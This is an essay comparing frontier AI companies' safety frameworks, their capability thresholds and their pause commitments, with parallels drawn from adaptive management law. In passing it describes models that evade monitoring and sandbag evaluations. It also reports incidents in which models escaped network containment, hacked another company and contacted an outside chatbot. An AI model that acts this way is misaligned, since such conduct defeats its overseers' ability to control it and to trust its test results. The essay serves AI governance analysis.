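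Anthropic specifies who decides more clearly than OpenAI does. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and how to respond to it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff makes recommendations that "OpenAI Leadership can approve or reject", and a board committee oversees the process. An outsider can't tell from this which leader would decide.

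OpenAI does slightly better on assumptions. When it accepts a model's risks, it has to record "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". This is close to what Dewar and colleagues asked of the Army's planners. The score is only partial because OpenAI doesn't promise to publish those conditions, and outsiders can't watch for them unless it does. Anthropic has to publish its reasoning, with redactions, but its policy doesn't require it to list what would prove that reasoning wrong.

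### Weapons and cyberattacks

Anthropic's first threshold for biological and chemical weapons covers AI that could significantly help people with a background such as an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The company already treats its strongest models as having this ability. It filters dangerous requests, restricts exemptions to trusted users, pays outsiders to find ways around the filters, and protects the models against theft.

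A higher threshold concerns new kinds of weapons. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a specialist it would otherwise have to recruit from the few hundred in the world. At this threshold, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat. Anthropic commits itself to less, promising only to apply protections at least as strong as the existing ones to more uses of the model and to send policy proposals to governments.

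OpenAI requires that a model's risks be sufficiently reduced before release if the model reaches its High threshold, and also during development if it reaches its Critical threshold. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, OpenAI designated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity because, with the right tools, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In August, OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run because it suspected the model was this capable and because of a recent security incident, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*.

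This supports Isaak Mengesha's finding in early 2026 that developers use internal triggers effectively. For misuse, the critics' claim is mostly wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published what they will do if a model can help build a known biological weapon, and both have put such measures into practice.

### Losing control of a model

The thresholds for loss of control are vaguer. Anthropic's applies to AI with extensive access to sensitive systems, once it is "plausible" that the AI could carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. "Plausible" is a low bar, which is sensible for something so dangerous. But at that point Anthropic mainly promises to report on the model's abilities and tendencies, the company's monitoring, and the overall risk. It expects to be able to argue strongly that the model won't commit such sabotage, but doesn't say what it will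 do if it can't.

OpenAI describes three tiers of ability. A model at the middle tier can do long projects about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection "across a variety of evaluation methods", including monitoring of its written reasoning. OpenAI calls these tiers "exploratory", except those that concern AI improving itself.

A model could stay below the middle tier by underperforming on purpose, for example by hiding a software flaw poorly enough that reviewers find it. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, which partly addresses the problem. For loss of control, this should be a firm rule.

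The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework had a related problem. It described two levels of ability to reason secretly about undermining human control. At the lower level, an automated system would monitor the model's written reasoning. At the higher level, this monitoring could no longer rule out that the model was undermining control, and the company was still researching what to do. The critics were right about the higher level at that point, because Google DeepMind had a signpost for the failure of its main safeguard but no prepared response. A revision that September extended the company's safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

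Some developers specify numerical thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found capability thresholds in nine companies' policies, and noted that xAI and Magic, a smaller company, relied much more than most on benchmark scores. Under xAI's August 2025 framework, a model could be released only if it lied less than half the time on MASK, which tests whether models under pressure contradict what they otherwise state as true.

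Anyone can check whether a model meets xAI's limit on lying, but a model that lies 49% of the time would pass. A scheming model could also pass by telling the truth on a well-known test. This is the clearest case of false precision in any of these frameworks, since the exact figure has little to do with whether people could lose control of the model. Critics can't say xAI set no conditions, but Anthropic's vaguer wording describes the actual danger more closely.

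### What Anthropic had ready in November

Faster AI research is the most precisely defined of Anthropic's thresholds related to loss of control. A model reaches this threshold if it could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers for no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also reached if the pace of progress doubles, the condition that METR examined. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms normally each triple in a year, for a ninefold gain. At double the pace, the gain in a year would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

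The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines Critical self-improvement as either a superhuman AI research scientist or developing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI and Anthropic use different baselines and also have lower thresholds, but a company that doubled its pace would have reached Anthropic's top threshold and might still be far from OpenAI's. Neither company shows why its multiple marks the start of serious danger.

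Anthropic's policy lists what the company plans to have in place when it reaches its threshold. Readers can compare that list with what was ready on November 10, the day Anthropic told investors it had reached the threshold.

| Preparation | Position on November 10, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ambitious security research | Two prototypes finished in September, with little work on physical security |
| Complete records of AI development, checked by AI | Due January 1, 2027 |
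| Systematic tests of alignment | In use, but the published goal retired in October |
| Internal attacks on its own filters that beat outsiders' attempts | Finished in October |
| Risk reports with outside review | METR had reviewed the August report's section on automated research |

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) compares the company's automated attacks with the best attempts by people seeking rewards. The automated attacks matched or beat those attempts in all 24 comparisons, and did in a day or two what had taken people weeks or months.

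Alignment is the weakest entry. Anthropic had planned to test its own alignment arguments thoroughly by building deliberately misaligned models and seeing whether its methods exposed them, but it did this "not as extensively as we had intended". It also tried having an AI check samples of its training data for conflicts with the principles it wants its models to follow. The check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. Stopping may have been a good use of staff time, but a check that has found nothing new can still be useful, and the company could have planted some bad data to find out whether this one worked. By October 19, three weeks before it announced that it had reached the threshold, Anthropic had no dated alignment goal.

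Anthropic acted on a forecast, so it may still have some months before the models arrive. It also suggests in the policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible. An adaptive planner would agree, because a threshold was set too late to serve as the first warning if a company reaches it and discovers that its records of AI development are still unfinished.

The roadmap expresses uncertainty better than the policy does. Anthropic attached labels such as "moderate confidence" to individual goals, and it has kept the old versions online. In May it wrote that it doubted it could disconnect its main systems from outside networks within one or two years, when powerful AI might already exist, but it still finished the preliminary study. The critics' claim is therefore unfair to the roadmap, except on alignment, where there is currently no goal to check.

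### If Anthropic can't show that a model is safe

Anthropic's policy for the most capable models separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The standard it recommends for the industry is a "strong argument" that a model won't enable or cause a catastrophe. Anthropic writes that it can't commit to meeting this standard alone, because if a careful company stopped development, the least careful ones would set the pace.

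It does promise to delay its own work in two situations:

- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will wait until it can make the strong argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until its own safety is at least as good as theirs.

Suppose Anthropic is a month ahead of a rival with poor safeguards, and neither company can show that its next model is safe. Neither promise covers this case. If Anthropic justified going ahead partly by pointing to the rival, it would have to explain this publicly and get approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be financially independent of the company. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases like this, but it doesn't say how it would decide.

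So the policy has branches, but none makes a firm commitment for a race with careless developers. Anthropic rewrote the policy because it thought such a race "looks likely enough that we want to prepare for it". The two promises also depend on evidence about rivals' unreleased models, which a company will rarely have. When the evidence is unclear, Anthropic is free to continue.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), addresses the possible failure of the whole approach, which the policy doesn't. He believes AI can be built safely and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This statement would be much more useful if it explained what might change the company's mind. Amodei also describes voluntary steps to slow development that he hopes "to formalize over time", so the written policy doesn't yet cover everything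 the company says it is doing.

### Why the policy became less exact

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy were more specific, but the company later dropped or changed some of the details. It had planned to build a safety buffer into its tests, so that a model that passed would still be safe after a sixfold increase in effective computing power. In October 2024 it admitted that its tests in one area hadn't been designed to establish that buffer, and that its methods couldn't give confident predictions of this kind. It had also required a full round of tests every three months. It finished one round three days late, found that the schedule encouraged rushed work, and changed the interval to six months.

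These examples support Shah's argument. The number six seemed to reflect knowledge, but Anthropic couldn't measure the quantity it described. In the current version of its policy, Anthropic writes that it can't give "highly specific advance detail" about which tests or safeguards it will need, and that a specific list of controls for future models is "overly rigid". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the original policy had also promised a pause if the required safeguards weren't ready.

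In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that under the replacement, the company promises to make a good argument and then "They decide what is a good argument". Anthropic partly agrees. It thinks outside bodies should eventually judge such arguments, but for now its own leaders decide. Outside reviewers must publish their opinion if a report covers Anthropic's most capable models and leaves out important information.

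Anthropic could keep the flexible standard but make it harder to weaken by stating in each report which findings would invalidate the argument. For example, if it argues that a model is safe because monitors catch 95% of planted sabotage, it could add that the argument fails below 90%. The figure would apply to one model for a few months, and Anthropic could change it in the next report with an explanation. OpenAI already has to write down such conditions, so Anthropic could copy the practice and OpenAI could publish the results.

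### If OpenAI's containment fails

OpenAI's plan for a failed safeguard is more concrete, largely because its safeguards failed in July 2026, when its models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, sets out different safeguards for research, use by employees and public release. The Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026) describes these safeguards in detail.

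During research, OpenAI doesn't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. It uses several barriers to keep models off the internet, has its strongest models attack those barriers to find weaknesses, and monitors everything the most capable models produce. If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically. Staff can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds through a central system called Control Room. If Control Room fails, the output stops too.

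On September 20, an agent in training used a badly configured part of the network to send questions to an outside chatbot. A monitor detected this within 15 minutes, and a person started investigating three minutes later, but the agent's work continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused the training and testing of its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent barriers.

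If 1,000 agents each took one action every ten seconds, they would take 3,500 actions in 35 seconds and 900,000 in two and a half hours. A fast switch therefore helps only if someone is ready to use it, or if the system is allowed to stop the work before anyone understands what happened. This is why OpenAI's automatic stop is a good prepared action.

OpenAI requires a model to pass tests of its alignment and of how easily people can monitor it before employees can use it outside the sealed research environment. The model can then reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. OpenAI calls this a large change in risk and relies more on alignment from then on. A model that failed the tests would presumably stay in research, which is a sensible contingency, but OpenAI doesn't give a pass mark.

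OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any large run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. OpenAI would like this documentation to become a full safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, as in aviation, but for now it calls that an "aspirational north star". The critics' claim is thus mostly wrong about OpenAI's response to a breach, but still right about how much evidence OpenAI needs before it gives a model more access.

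### The top of the scale

None of these companies has a threshold labelled superintelligence, though OpenAI's highest tier for loss of control comes closest. A model at that tier is "superior to the most expert humans" at most complex projects, and people can't reliably tell whether it is evading their control, even by monitoring its written reasoning.

OpenAI's response is general. It won't release a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. But such a model could do harm long before release, and the governance framework covers only some cases of purely internal use. The November safeguards cover training, but they depend heavily on monitoring, which a model at this tier can evade. The barriers and the 35-second switch would still be there, but someone would have to know when to use the switch.

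The Preparedness Framework fills part of this gap. A superhuman AI research scientist would count as Critical, and OpenAI has said it would halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. This commitment is stronger than anything in Anthropic's current policy. But OpenAI hasn't said what evidence would let it resume development if monitoring no longer worked, so its plan for superintelligence still lacks the hardest part of what critics have asked for.

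## Whether written conditions hold when they become costly

OpenAI's promise to halt development at its Critical level matters only if the company keeps it when halting is expensive. The same is true of every trigger in an adaptive plan, because people can ignore a trigger, as most pilots do with the go-around rule, or rewrite it before it applies.

### Shah's case against promises

Shah told 80,000 Hours that if a company makes a commitment in a blog post and later wants to get out of it, it will find a way. He also thinks rules written before the evidence is available are weak even if nobody repeals them, because clever people with a reason to get around a rule will manage to. He thinks a rule strict enough to stop them would burden companies more than they would accept in today's political climate.

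For the same reason, Shah prefers modest promises. Critics called Google's first frontier safety framework unambitious and complained that it never used the word "commit". Shah thinks it gave the public a more accurate picture of what Google would do than Anthropic's stronger language gave of what Anthropic would do. He works for Google, so the view is convenient for him, but Anthropic's later history mostly supports it.

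Shah would rather have outside experts judge what companies actually do. Wiblin compared this to central banks, whose staff monitor commercial banks' books and talk to the banks constantly, and Shah said that was almost exactly the model he wanted. If such oversight isn't politically possible yet, he would start with careful scorecards such as AI Lab Watch, which one person runs by reading the companies' safety documents line by line.

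Wiblin replied that Shah can rely on his colleagues' good intentions because he knows them, while outsiders can't check those intentions. Outsiders also can't easily campaign for a company to do whatever turns out to be right, so they press for specific actions that will probably help. Promises can also help rivals coordinate. If two developers would each wait for better safeguards as long as the other did, each needs to know what the other will do.

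He suggested that companies could at least promise access to qualified auditors. Shah liked this better but could imagine it backfiring. Tests of whether a model can help build weapons produce dangerous information, and an auditor might guard it less well than Google does. A company could address much of this risk by including security standards for auditors in the promise.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

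Shah's main example of a promise that didn't hold was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which had already lost some of its strong wording. What Anthropic did about two months after the interview is a much better example.

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safety procedures for a given level of danger. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a reply to the British government, the company called the pledge to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of its policy.

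The pledge was never absolute, because the board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic also reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe. But the company wrote in a footnote that it would not be acceptable for its own models to pose a catastrophic risk just because other companies' models did.

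Anthropic (2026) keeps a dated history of the policy, which shows how the conditions changed.

| Version | Main change to the conditions |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pledge to pause, with an exception for extreme emergencies |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| 2.2, May 2025 | The security standard for the next level no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
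| 3.0, February 2026 | Pledge dropped |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Anthropic states more clearly that it remains free to pause |
| 3.2, April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |

Anthropic made the change in May 2025, the same month it first put that security standard into effect. In March 2025, it still described the whole policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

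Version 3.0 replaced the pledge with public safety goals, regular risk reports and promises to delay that depend on what rivals do. GovAI, an AI governance research institute, points out that Anthropic used to start with demanding safeguards, which it might lower if rivals didn't match them, but now starts with less demanding ones, which it will raise if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

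Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models also come out before such trials end.

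Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but ambiguous results persuaded few people, and American politics had turned towards competition and growth. The company also doubted that it could meet its highest standards alone. RAND had judged the strictest level of security "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from national security agencies. Another reason was Anthropic's worry that careless rivals would set the pace.

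The policy did change the company's behaviour while it was in force. Anthropic says it developed better filters against weapons requests to comply, and in May 2025 it applied the stricter safeguards without being sure that its models had crossed the threshold. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the first version. Anthropic kept to the conditions when the burden was reasonable, but rewrote them when the next ones might require a long pause that its rivals wouldn't join.

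### Adaptation or retreat

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote the GovAI assessment, disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They thought Anthropic had three choices: keep the pledge and fall behind, keep it and use the exception for rivals, or drop it openly. They preferred dropping it openly because the exception would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. They hadn't expected Anthropic to pause anyway.

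They still saw a loss, because a company that stopped work at great cost would have sent a believable warning, and a report that admits high risk while justifying a launch won't have the same effect. They worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. They also thought Anthropic could have made more promises that didn't depend on rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability.

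Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, agrees that announcing the change was better than quietly breaking the pledge later, but he objects that people had relied on the pledge. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had once rebuked a critic who said the conditions for a pause were unclear. Hubinger now says he meant only that the policy stated the conditions clearly, not that they would never change.

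These critics don't want Anthropic to pause just because it once said it would. Habryka thinks that the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should hold the company accountable for breaking its word. Mowshowitz has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost.

Outsiders can't see a company's motives, but they can compare a change with what the company wrote earlier. In 2024, Anthropic named a circumstance in which it might lower its safeguards. In version 3.0, it wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones race ahead, "has not yet arisen". So it changed the rule before it needed the exception. This gave outsiders more warning, but Anthropic never had to show that the exception applied.

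Some of Anthropic's reasons are also better than others. It learned that its thresholds were ambiguous by testing models against them, so replacing them with a more flexible standard was a real adaptation. The possibility that rivals might be reckless is a weaker reason, because Anthropic had already considered it in 2023 and refused to treat it as an excuse. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, said the company had misjudged how favourable the policy environment would be by now. That is new information, but it mostly concerns how much Anthropic would give up by keeping its promise to pause, and such a promise is supposed to hold even when it requires sacrifice.

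Anthropic would answer that pausing alone might not reduce the danger. This could be true, but the company benefits from that judgment. On the Thames, the Environment Agency brought expensive work forward when the evidence got worse. By contrast, Anthropic's changes in May 2025 and February 2026 made its obligations easier to meet, although it later strengthened outside review. Its record on the pause looks more like a retreat than an adaptation, though the retreat was honest and perhaps the right decision.

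### Adaptive management in court

American environmental agencies have also promised to adapt, but people can sue them over those promises. In the 1970s the ecologist C. S. Holling and his colleagues proposed adaptive management, in which officials set goals, predict what an action will do, monitor the results and adjust. By the 2000s most major federal agencies that manage land, water and wildlife had adopted the term.

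Ruhl and Fischman (2010), in *Adaptive Management in the Courts*, call what many agencies practised as adaptive management "a/m-lite". Officials rarely tested predictions, and in the worst cases they promised only a loosely described response to whatever happened. Ruhl and Fischman blame tight budgets and political conflict more than bad faith, but they warn that such a plan can become a pretext for putting off hard decisions. They cite the legal scholar Holly Doremus, who criticised agencies for using the approach "without any enforceable requirements for learning".

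By May 2010, federal courts had issued 31 decisions on the legality of adaptive management. The government lost more than half, though not always because of the adaptive part. Ruhl and Fischman call this a poor record, since judges usually defer to agencies. It looks less unusual when compared with the Forest Service's record of winning only 57.6% of 729 lawsuits over its management decisions. The courts generally liked adaptive management in principle, but they wouldn't accept it as a substitute for showing that a plan met legal standards.

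The clearest example concerns the delta smelt, a small fish that lives only in the delta of the Sacramento and San Joaquin rivers in California, where two of the world's largest water projects pump out water. In 2005 the US Fish and Wildlife Service concluded, relying partly on an adaptive plan, that the projects could pump more without endangering the species, although the previous autumn's survey had found fewer smelt than ever before.

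The plan's triggers included the smelt's location, the water temperature and the number of fish the pumping stations caught. When conditions reached a trigger, a group of biologists decided whether to meet. If they met, they could recommend measures such as pumping less, but a team of managers could reject the recommendation. Oliver Wanger, a federal judge, struck this part of the plan down in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Kempthorne* (2007). He called the plan in substance "an organizational flow chart" and found that it required officials to follow the process but never to protect the fish.

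California's water department replied that fixed responses would destroy the plan's flexibility. One trigger, for example, was meant to alert people, so catching a single young smelt in May or June was enough to reach it. Wanger accepted that adaptive plans need flexibility but ruled that the law also requires reasonable certainty that someone will act. He contrasted the plan with one for the Natomas Basin, north of Sacramento, where anyone who developed land had to pay a conservation fee, although officials could adjust the amount as they learned more.

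An AI developer could write conditions the same way. It could promise to withdraw a model's access to the company's training systems if the model fails a given test, without specifying how long the restriction will last or what will replace it. Anthropic's current sabotage threshold is closer to the smelt plan, because reaching it mainly obliges the company to write a report.

The Fish and Wildlife Service issued a new opinion in 2008 with more definite triggers. One set of protections began when the water reached 12°C or when officials found a female that had spawned. Water users challenged the opinion, but an appeals court largely upheld it in 2014. Enforceable triggers can make officials act, but they can't ensure that the action is enough. The smelt kept declining, and from 2018 the autumn survey found none for several years in a row.

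Later work mostly supports Wanger's approach. In 2012 Courtney Schultz and Martin Nie argued that agencies should commit in advance to specific actions if monitoring shows specific results, which would make the agencies easier to hold to account. The environmental group EDF (2018) concluded that courts tend to uphold plans that describe their monitoring and thresholds for action in enough detail.

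Enforcement can also discourage learning. Fischman and Ruhl, in *Judging Adaptive Management Practices of U.S. Agencies*, find that adaptive management, which needs flexibility, still fits poorly with a legal system that values openness, public participation and final decisions. If every adjustment needs a new study and may lead to a lawsuit, officials have a reason to avoid adjusting. Craig and Ruhl (2014), in *Designing Administrative Law for Adaptive Management*, therefore want to change administrative law to suit adaptive management. Their concern is close to Shah's, but they would solve it by redesigning the rules instead of relying on promises of good judgment.

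### Holding back without a published trigger

Companies sometimes hold back even when no published condition requires it. Reuters reported in September 2026 (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*) that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. It was reportedly more deceptive and worse at keeping to the tasks it was allowed to do.

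On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

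These decisions count against the view that companies will never hold back, and support Shah's advice to judge them by what they do. But the effect of the six-week training delay may be small. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. This is probably because smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to fix serious weaknesses, but it probably isn't the extended, costly pause that would make Mowshowitz admit he was wrong.

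Voluntary decisions like these also give outsiders little to rely on. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Without a published pass mark, outsiders can't tell whether it was much safer than the shelved model or only slightly safer. People hear about the launches a company cancels but not about the ones that went ahead after similar doubts. A rival deciding whether to slow down can't count on Anthropic to do the same next time.

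### What makes a condition bind

State laws have begun to make some promises enforceable. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If they change it significantly, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers.

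New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that the law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report critical incidents. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

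These laws mostly let companies decide what their frameworks promise. A developer can weaken its framework if it follows the legal steps, and the threat of a penalty gives it a reason to promise less from the start. Anthropic meets its legal duties partly through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so a state may not be able to enforce a promise in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy.

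The fines are small too. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, which is less than a day's revenue for the smallest company the law covers. The fine alone would give a company little reason to obey if delaying a launch would cost it far more, though an investigation and bad publicity could cost it more than the fine. Mengesha's bonds would address this if they were large enough.

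Outside audits help less if they cover only procedure. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures, but it says the review won't cover "substantive outcomes". A company could pass such a review by publishing every report on time, even if the reports showed that its models were becoming more dangerous. Shah's auditors would be more useful because they would look at the substance.

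Auditors could also help rivals coordinate. Anthropic's promises to delay depend on evidence about its rivals that it will often lack. An auditor with access to several developers could tell each of them whether the others were meeting an agreed condition, without revealing their secrets. Each company could then promise to wait as long as the others did, and that promise would be easier to keep than a promise to wait alone.

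A company also needs rules for changing its rules. Anthropic's board has to approve changes to its policy, and the company publishes them by the day they take effect, but it doesn't have to give advance notice. A stricter rule would let a company tighten a condition immediately but require it to announce any loosening six months ahead. Under such a rule, Anthropic could not have narrowed its security standard in the same month that it first applied the standard. It would have had to announce the change the previous November, meet the original standard, or admit that it had fallen short.

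A waiting period would sometimes keep a bad rule in place. If a company had promised to train its models on alignment research and then learned that this was dangerous, it shouldn't have to continue for another six months. The company could allow faster changes when an outside reviewer agrees that the old rule is making its models less safe. The burden of keeping a rule, or a rival's refusal to follow it, would not be enough to justify a faster change.
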